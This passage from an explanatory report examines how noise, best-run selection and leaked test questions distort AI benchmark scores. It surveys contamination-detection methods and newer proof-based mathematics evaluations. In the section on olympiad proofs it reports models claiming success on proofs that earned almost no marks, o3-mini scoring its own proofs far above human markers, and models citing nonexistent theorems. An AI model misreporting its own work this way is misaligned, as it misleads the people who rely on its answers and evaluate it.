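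Most of the sampling noise comes from tasks at the edge of a model's ability, because tasks it always passes or always fails add none. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted the same 32 test cases five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

### Training the same model again

Testing on more questions or drawing more samples doesn't reduce training noise. Measuring it requires training the model again, which is expensive, so few people do it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one model to reason in Greek in three separate runs, with the same data and settings but different seeds. At test time, each version always chose its most probable next token, to remove sampling noise. The three versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions.

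The 7.7-point range was larger than the authors' ±3.4-point margin for question noise. It was also larger than every effect of better data or a different recipe that they had found by comparing single training runs, so they abandoned five conclusions. Part of the problem was formatting. The weakest version left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

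Three runs give only a rough idea of the noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but their 95% interval for it is 2.3 to 27.7. Training noise can also be much smaller. In one setting Li and colleagues tried, three short training runs averaged 35.2%, 34.9% and 36.6%, hardly more spread out than repeat tests of a single trained model.

Training noise matters more for claims about a method, such as whether reinforcement learning improves reasoning, than for claims about a particular model. If OpenAI was lucky when it trained o3-preview, it got a better model, and that luck is no reason to doubt the model's score.

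### Why the best run overstates ability

In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. Its best run matched Claude Opus's best, but the model couldn't reproduce that score reliably. Reporting only the best of several runs selects for lucky scores.

The size of the bias depends on the noise and the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's true average. For DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, that would add about 9 points to an average of 51.5%. The next run would probably score near the average again. Choosing the best of many model variants creates a similar bias.

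Taking the most common answer among many samples is different because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a user could do the same with new problems. Pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of *k* samples is correct, does require the correct answers. It is a legitimate measure of what a model can achieve in several tries, but it isn't comparable with a single-sample score. One small model that Li and colleagues tested averaged 34% with one sample and reached 59% on pass@8.

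### What chance can explain

Chance can easily explain small gaps between models. If one model scores 88% and another 91% on 100 questions, the 3-point gap has a standard error of about 4.3 points without pairing their answers by question, so their order could well change on another run or set of questions.

It might even explain o3-preview's lead over o1 on AIME 2024, if both scores came from votes among samples. o3-preview solved 29 of the 30 problems and o1 solved 25. The evidence for a real difference is strongest if o3-preview solved everything o1 did, plus four more. But if the models were equally good, each of those four disagreements would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight, so even this is weak evidence. With o1's single-sample score of 74.4% as the baseline, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors by the simple formula, which is harder to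 explain by luck.

The ARC result and the rise on FrontierMath from under 2% to over 25% are both far outside the range of chance. If answers aren't paired by question, the standard error of the gap between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For o3-preview's 75.7% and GPT-4o's 5%, this is 4.8 points, so the gap of about 71 points is nearly 15 standard errors. o3-preview's lead is more than 6 standard errors over o1's best score of 35%, and 3.4 over the 53.6% of Berman's system. If o3-preview's true success rate had been 35%, the probability of solving at least 75 of 100 puzzles would have been less than one in a trillion. An unusually easy set of puzzles can't explain the gap either, because the earlier systems faced the same set.

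## Experiments that test for leaked questions

Running a test again cannot reveal a leak, so researchers search the training data for the questions, check whether a model can recite them, or change them and see whether the score drops. Each method misses some leaks, partly because benchmark questions can enter training data in several ways.

### Four kinds of exposure

The simplest kind is verbatim leakage, where the training data contain the exact test questions, usually with their answers. A model can then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Of the four kinds, only this one can inflate a score with no gain in ability.

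Leaked paraphrases are harder to judge. Reworded questions can remain in the training data after a developer removes the originals, and *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* points out that solution fragments, discussions and synthetic text can remain too. A model that trains on such material may learn the method as well as the answer, so part of the gain can be real, though perhaps narrow.

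Some developers train on the practice tasks that a benchmark's makers publish, as OpenAI did with ARC's public training puzzles. This training does make the model better at that kind of task, so its score is a fair measure of that skill but weaker evidence of how well it would do on unfamiliar tasks.

A developer can also tune a model to a test's format, such as the required answer layout. This raises the score without making the model better at the problems, but it corrects a score that was too low rather than inflating it. For example, the Greek-language model's score was too low because it often left out the requested answer line.

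### Searching the training data

The most direct method is a text search. A developer splits each test question into short runs of text, looks for them in the training data and deletes any matches. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

A text search misses reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* measured how many of these were in the public training data of Olmo 3. The researchers converted the test questions and about 260 gigabytes of training text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar content. They took the closest matches for each test question and had a language model judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. They found at least one such duplicate for every short Python problem in MBPP and for 76%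 of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces.

No single published text filter caught more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The Olmo team's filtering had also let verbatim copies through. One of its reinforcement learning datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The team has since fixed this.

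Researchers outside the company cannot search the training data of a closed model such as o3-preview, so they have to look for signs of a leak in what the model writes.

### Asking a model to finish the question

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models only the first part of each test question and let them continue. One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given the first 40% of the question, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word and then gave the right answer, 7. Meta's similarly sized Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question about divisors.

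The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question exactly when they saw the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%. This is hard to explain except by a leak, since even an excellent mathematician can't solve a problem when two fifths of it is missing.

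A model that recites a question has almost certainly seen it in training, but a model that can't recite it may still have seen it, or a paraphrase of it. The tester also has to remove enough text, because some endings are easy to guess. When the models were given the first 80% of each question, Qwen completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems and Llama 10%, although both models are older than that exam.

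### What the leak did to claims about reinforcement learning

Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. That would have meant the model needed hardly any real feedback to reason better. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, random rewards, which marked each answer right or wrong by coin toss, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but not Llama's.

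Part of the gain came from format. Qwen's score dropped sharply when the questions came in the official chat layout, and much of the gain from training only restored the score it had reached without that layout. To find out whether leaked answers explained the rest, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, which no model can have seen. They trained Qwen on expressions with five and ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it.

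They attribute the effect of random rewards to the training algorithm, which discourages large changes. When rewards are random, the algorithm pushes a token's probability back whenever it has moved more than 20% from its old value. A probability of 85% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it past 100%, so the algorithm never pushes it down, only up. Training on random rewards therefore strengthens whatever the model was already very likely to write, including memorised answers.

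Long sums differ from MATH-500 in more ways than being new, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out that random rewards bring out some habit that helps with word problems. But a leak would also explain why, in the re-tests of small reasoning models, a model built on Qwen2.5-Math improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. Wu and colleagues recommend testing such methods on clean benchmarks and on several model families. A gain that appears only for Qwen on older mathematics tests is poor evidence that a training method improves reasoning.

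### Letting a model write past its answer

Giving a model the first half of a question reveals part of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes a stricter method for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. The researchers give the model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answers. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same style. The researchers count a leak only if the model writes out a different question from the same test, complete with any answer options and the stored answer, none of which was in the prompt.

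The researchers ran this experiment on 20 benchmarks and four base models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Tencent's Hy3-preview, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash. After solving one HumanEval programming problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake ("examble") from the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong.

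| | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic), leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge), leaked | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500, leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
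| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with no credit for leaked questions | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last and MiMo from second to third, while Hy3 rose from third to first. On HumanEval alone, ERNIE's score dropped from 100% to 3.7%.

The researchers found few or no leaks on most of the 20 benchmarks, though finding none does not prove that the training data were free of test questions. The method can also raise false alarms. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ by one word, because a model given one sentence can easily produce the other. The researchers don't treat those matches as leaks.

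The adjusted averages underestimate ability, because they give a model no credit for leaked questions it could have solved anyway. ERNIE's scores on the questions with no detected leak can be worked out from the published figures. On GPQA it answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the others, a gap far too large to be due to chance, so its overall score of 59% looks about nine points too high. The other three models had no detected leaks on that test and scored 48% to 51%. ERNIE's gap was only about six points on GSM8K (92% and 86.5%) and less than two on OpenBookQA. If the average included only questions with no detected leak, ERNIE would score about 84 and still come first.

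That calculation is probably too generous. ERNIE also reproduced the text of another 10% of the GPQA questions without matching all of the options or the answer, so some of the "clean" questions may have leaked too. The leaked questions may also have been easier to begin with. ERNIE's average without leaked questions is likely between 69 and 84, and over most of that range it would not be the highest of the four.

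The same study tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a finished model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for leaks from the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. Hidden tests check whether a model has completed each task. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers prompted Kimi to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task doesn't mention them. An automatic judge found such hidden rules in Kimi's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

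A model can follow a task's hidden rule by guessing it, without having seen leaked questions. A musician could guess the vocal ranges of a Bach chorale, for example, and a stronger model will guess more such rules than a weaker one. The study cites better evidence of a leak from Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule and found that Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

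### Rewriting the questions

If a model has memorised an answer, changing the numbers in the question makes that answer wrong. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024), an early example of this method, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of new names and numbers. The score of Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% on the originals to an average of 79.1% on the new versions, and that of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

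Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical rewritten set, which suggests that questions leaked. But the evidence for any single model is often weak. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the 50 rewritten sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so a 6-point drop is not very unusual. The 25 comparisons are also not independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions.

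Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models at the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's result. Their best-known figure, a drop of up to 65 points, came from a different experiment, in which they added an irrelevant remark to each question. That experiment tests whether a model is easily distracted, so a model could fail it without having seen any of the test questions before.

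*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a more recent example, MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger, but the modified tasks may be harder. To rule that out, a tester would need a model that had not been trained on the originals. Rewriting questions can also miss a leak, because a model that learned the solution method from a leaked question can apply it to new numbers.

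### Contamination scores for MATH and GSM8K

Another family of tests uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, October 2026) applied one of these tests, CoDeC, to five small models. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to a test question, then measures it again with other questions from the same benchmark placed in front. These extra examples usually make unfamiliar text easier to predict, so if they make the question less probable, CoDeC flags it as memorised. The contamination score is the percentage of questions it flags.

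| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (training data older than both tests) | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2 | 34.9 |
| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 70.8 | 78.1 |

Pythia's scores give a rough idea of the false-alarm rate, and every newer model scores well above Pythia. Senatorov and colleagues infer that models can solve much of the MATH test by recall. The scores don't establish this, because CoDeC tests whether the wording is familiar to the model, not whether the model remembers the answers.

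For their own experiments, they rewrote GSM8K more radically, keeping each story but giving the signs for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division new meanings, which the prompt explains. A memorised answer is then wrong, and all five models had a contamination score of zero on the new version. Arithmetic with redefined signs is also harder, so low accuracy on the new version doesn't show how much a leak had inflated accuracy on the old one. A low contamination score also doesn't rule out a leak in a reasoning model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that existing detectors work poorly on such models.

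### Writing a matched new test

The most convincing method is to write a new test that is as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (May 2024). People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from a language model, with the same mix of solution lengths as the original. After checking the answers and matching their size to those in GSM8K, the researchers kept 1,205 problems and called the set GSM1k.

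The researchers also checked that GSM1k was as hard as GSM8K. When other people had to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two language models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

Scores fell by up to 8 points on GSM1k, the new test, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size. The leading models showed almost no drop. Even models that had overfitted (learned the test rather than the skill) could often solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only that model from leaks. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that a strong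 enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

A matched test takes a lot of work, and its questions can themselves leak once testers send them to companies' models. It can also miss leaked paraphrases. *Soft Contamination* trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half left out of training, so a matched new test would have shown no drop. The score on a related test of detective stories stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned MuSR rather than reasoning in general. This evidence is weak, because Olmo's score on the detective stories was close to chance from the start. In a more realistic experiment, with four reworded copies of each question per 10,000 training examples, three models gained 10 to 11 points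 on unseen MuSR questions.

### Private ARC tasks that resemble public ones

ARC's official scores come from unpublished puzzles, so a model can't normally have memorised the answers. But *ARC Prize 2025* describes a form of contamination that it calls knowledge-dependent overfitting. If the private puzzles are too similar to the public ones, a reasoning model trained on a lot of public ARC material can do well on the private puzzles without being equally good at unfamiliar problems. The organisers believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether developers are doing it deliberately.

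ARC's test software gives a model each grid as rows of digits and does not mention ARC or colours. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, the colours ARC uses for those digits. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material and recognised the format from the digits alone.

Knowing the colours doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle. Gemini's remark is strong evidence that it was exposed to public ARC material, but little can be inferred from it about how much that exposure helped, and the organisers say they cannot measure the effect. They responded by designing a third version with a completely different format. This kind of exposure weakens the claim that o3-preview can handle unfamiliar tasks much more than the claim that some system could solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

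### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks it had helped create in 2024. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in a public Python project. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check the result. Over the previous six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark.

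One problem was faulty tests. Software engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved without inside knowledge, a model that lacks this knowledge can score at most about 84%.

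The other reason was that questions had leaked. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the official solution, so in the clearest cases of leakage a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

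Leaked fixes distort results more when hidden tests require details that the task doesn't state. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name a test requires, even when a better programmer who has never seen the fix would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the task did not call for and the software version that introduced it.

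OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added, so readers can't use its analysis to correct old scores. The analysis is a good reason to ignore small gains near the top of the scale, but not to dismiss the large gains of earlier years. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks.

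### When a leak does not raise the score

Leaked questions do not always raise a model's score measurably. Wang and colleagues tested this by deliberately leaking test questions to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned it on the questions together with worked answers from a stronger model, its average on six benchmarks rose by 8.8 points more than with clean data. When the questions appeared only in a short period of reinforcement learning, with rewards but no worked answers, there was no significant gain.

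The *Soft Contamination* experiments also had mixed results. Training on most kinds of reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised the model's HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so some of what it learned was probably real programming skill.

How much a leak matters therefore depends on whether the answers leaked too, how often the model saw them, and whether it could have solved the questions anyway. Outsiders can rarely check this for a closed model. They usually have to rely on the company's account of its training data, even when the company had access to the problems, as OpenAI did with part of FrontierMath. Questions written after a model was trained avoid most of these difficulties because the model cannot have seen them.

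## New competition problems and unsolved mathematics

Mathematics competitions publish new problems every year. If a tester runs an existing model on them straight away, leaked questions can hardly raise its score. If the model scores lower on the new paper than on an older one from the same competition, the difference gives an estimate of how much a leak inflated the older score.

Three things can distort the estimate:

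- One year's paper may be harder than another's, as the scores on AIME papers since 1983 suggest.
- A new paper may contain problems that have been on the internet in some form for years.
- A developer may update the model after the exam, with the new problems in its training data.

If the new exam is harder than the old one, the model's score drops further and a leak looks bigger than it was. The leak looks smaller if the new exam reuses old problems or the model was updated after the exam came out, because both raise the new score.

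### How MathArena works

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, turned this design into a continuing project. When a competition publishes its problems, the researchers copy the problems, check the copies by hand and run the models within hours or, at most, a few days. Each model attempts every problem four times with the settings its developer recommends, and its score is the average, with no voting among answers. A program compares each final answer with the official one, a language model checks the program's verdict, and a person reviews any disagreement. The researchers have tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, and their leaderboard marks every model released after the competition it was tested on.

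They use human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Suppose a person needed 60% to finish in the top tenth in 2024 but only 50% in 2025 (these figures are invented). A model that scores 50% on the 2025 contest should score about 60% on the 2024 one, so a score of 75% would be 15 points higher than expected. The correction works only if the same problems are hard for models and people, which isn't always so. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on the same project, found that the best models did slightly worse on Kangaroo, a picture-based contest for middle-school pupils, than on AIME.

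### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

Many models scored higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results predicted, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, had the largest gap. It scored 33% on the 2025 problems and beat its predicted 2024 score by about 40 points. Balunovic and colleagues attribute these gaps to contamination. This fits the recitation tests, in which another Alibaba model completed a fifth of the AIME 2024 questions word for word and none of the 2025 ones.

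They made the same comparison for HMMT, a harder contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, and found a much smaller gap between the two years. They think developers are less likely to have trained on HMMT problems because the contest is less well known.

An excess of 10 points means little for a single model. With four attempts at each of 30 problems, the gap between two years' scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points for a model near 50%, and more if attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The fact that so many models deviated in the same direction is stronger evidence, but they all faced the same 60 problems, and the 2024 set may simply have suited language models. The HMMT result makes that less likely as a general explanation, and a favorable problem set could not account for an excess of 40 points anyway.

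Some models scored no lower on newer problems. OpenAI had reported single-sample scores on AIME 2024 of 9.3% for GPT-4o and 74.4% for o1. On AIME 2025, Balunovic and colleagues measured 11.7% for GPT-4o and 81.7% for o1 at medium reasoning effort. The settings may have differed, so the small rises are not evidence of improvement, but there is no sign that a leak had inflated either older score.

Results on the new problems also confirmed that reasoning models were a real advance. On HMMT 2025, GPT-4o scored 5.8%, o1 scored 48.3%, and o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3 that OpenAI released in January 2025, scored 67.5%. All three models predate the exam, so leaked questions from it cannot explain the rise of more than 60 points.

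The comparison's implications for o3-preview, which scored 96.7% on the 2024 problems, are less clear. An excess of 10 to 20 points would be about as large as its whole lead over o1, which was 13 or 22 points depending on how OpenAI sampled the answers. Its lead over GPT-4o is far too large for such an excess to explain.

### Near-copies of new problems

Balunovic and colleagues also checked whether the new problems were really new. Using an AI search tool, they found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem online. The first AIME problem, for example, asks in which number bases *b* the number written "17" divides the number written "97". In base *b* those numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora which values of *b* make 9*b* + 7 divisible by *b* + 7.

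Balunovic and colleagues concluded that the eight problems did not affect the overall results, although they are worth 27 points, enough in principle to ruin the test. Most were among the easier ones, and a strong model would have solved them anyway. The near-copies could matter more for a weak model that can solve only a handful of AIME problems.

The third distortion, late updates, affects the top of their AIME 2025 table. GPT-5 leads with 95%, but OpenAI released it months after the exam, so that score is as open to contamination as an older model's score on AIME 2024. The AIME 2025 questions were unseen only for models released before February 2025.

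### Correct answers and correct proofs

AIME and HMMT check only the final answer. A model can get the answer right by spotting a pattern in small cases, without being able to show that the pattern always holds. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) requires full proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the six 2025 USAMO problems, starting within hours of the problems' release.

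Four people marked the proofs. Each had competed for their country at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of its team selection. They practised on three problems from the previous year and wrote a marking scheme for each new problem, with up to seven points and credit for partial progress. Two of them marked each solution independently. Each model attempted each problem four times, and the scores below are averages out of 42. The AIME scores are from MathArena.

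| Model | AIME 2025 (answers) | USAMO 2025 (proofs, out of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 0.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.8% | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.2% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 70.0% | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 91.7% | 8.0 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 89.2% | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 89.2% | 12.6 |

o3-mini got seven in eight of the AIME answers right and earned 2% of the marks for proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 10.3 points. Petrov and colleagues count it as available before the problems came out, but *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best earlier model at just under 5%, which would exclude it. The last three models in the table came out after the exam, and the markers knew more about whose work they were marking in those cases.

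The most common fault was bad logic, such as unjustified steps. The models also skipped essential steps, calling them "trivial", and Gemini cited theorems that do not seem to exist. The fifth problem asks for all whole numbers *k* for which a certain formula gives a whole number. QwQ correctly found that every even number qualifies but gave 2 as its final answer, apparently because it had been trained to end with a single number. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on that problem.

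Almost every attempt ended with a claim of success. The only exceptions Petrov and colleagues noted were two attempts by o3 at the second problem. Language models were also poor markers. When o3-mini marked its own proofs, it gave them 19.5 points instead of 0.9. Proof scores from that period may therefore be inflated if a model did the marking.

The low USAMO scores were good evidence in early 2025 against the claim that high AIME scores meant olympiad-level mathematics in general, but they did not weaken the narrower claim about AIME-style problems. They do not prove that the AIME scores were due to leaks, because o3-mini earned its 86.7% on AIME problems that were also new. The USAMO problems are harder, and developers had trained these models mainly on questions with answers that a program can check.

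### From gold medals to perfect scores

That weakness did not last long. At the IMO in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score (Chen 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Publicly available models did much worse on the same exam. Balunovic and colleagues' markers gave 16 points to GPT-5, 13.3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 to o3, while a bronze medal required 19.

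Even those scores depended heavily on selection. Each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and human markers graded only the winner. One marker looked at some of the raw attempts and estimated that the scores would have been below 10% without this step.

Scores on the 2026 exams were much higher. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT and 98.2% on the USAMO, where the best models of early 2025 had earned a few percent. GPT-5.5 came out in April, after all three exams, so it might have seen the problems. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, before the USAMO, scored 74.4% and 47.0% on it, so most of the improvement does not depend on possible exposure to the problems. Three language models marked the USAMO proofs, and people then reviewed every solution.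 GPT-5.4's marks were close to those of the human markers, but the other two models still gave some solutions too many marks.

In another test, the official jury of the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, marked AI solutions to its December 2025 paper. A DeepSeek system scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), got perfect scores at the IMO in Shanghai in July 2026. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, had to submit by a deadline without human help, and sent their solutions to the organisers for marking.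 Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. An investor at Menlo Ventures then gave the problems to four more systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 out of 42 for each, but this informal test counts for less than the official marking.

### A Korean entrance examination

Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, took even more care to exclude leaks. The CSAT is South Korea's university entrance exam, taken by more than half a million people each year. The people who write the exam spend about 40 days before it in isolation, without phones or computers. On 13 November 2025, seven researchers typed out all 46 mathematics questions and began testing within two hours of the official release. They tested 24 models, all of which existed before that day. Every question had a whole-number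 answer.

With Korean text and no images, GPT-5 Codex answered all 46 questions correctly. Grok 4 scored 97.8%, GPT-5 and the small open model gpt-oss-20B both scored 95.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 80.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 21.7%. The paper describes these scores as weighted by the points for each question, but they match the unweighted percentage of questions answered correctly. Across all the models, scores were above 90% on the easier questions and about 71% on the hardest.

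Each question is worth 2.2 points, so the order of the top few models means little. The wording of the instructions could matter more than the choice of model. MiniMax M2 scored 82.6% with Korean instructions and 97.8% with English ones, with the questions in Korean both times.

Pyeon and colleagues measured how well the models could do unseen school mathematics. They did not run the same models on earlier CSAT papers, so their results can't show how much leaks had inflated scores elsewhere. The results do offer a rough check on AIME 2025 scores from models released after that exam. gpt-oss-20B had scored 89.2% on AIME and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 84.2%, and neither did drastically worse on the CSAT, whose questions it could not have seen. The check is rough because the CSAT is for university applicants in general and AIME is for olympiad candidates.

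### Problems that nobody had solved

Even a new exam question may resemble an older one, and its author already knows the answer. An open problem has no known answer, so a model that proves a conjecture mathematicians have failed to prove for decades cannot have memorised the proof from its training data. The model may have learned a great deal from published work on the problem, as any mathematician would. The only exception would be if someone had already solved the problem and experts had overlooked the solution, which is possible for an obscure problem but very unlikely for a famous one.

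On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how much the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers the next day, and it passed.

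A computer check removes the problem that Petrov and colleagues had found with written proofs, since a model can't pass it with an argument that only sounds convincing. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that people still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis and not something that only looks like it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, two groups that support work in Lean, endorsed the Lean proof as a proof of the original conjecture.

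In September, OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann announcement.

Leaks and luck can't explain a checked proof of a famous conjecture, so the likelihood ratio for the claim that some system can do such mathematics is enormous. Other claims need information that a proof doesn't contain. Unlike a benchmark score, a proof doesn't come with the number of problems the system attempted. A system that solved two of five famous problems would be a much more reliable mathematician than one that solved two of 500, but the proofs would look the same. Cost also matters if the claim is about what ordinary users can do. A headline in Williams's newsletter described OpenAI as spending millions to solve Navier–Stokes.

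A proof also doesn't show how much of the work the human did. Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Other mathematicians will find it hard to judge his contribution from the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it unreadable.

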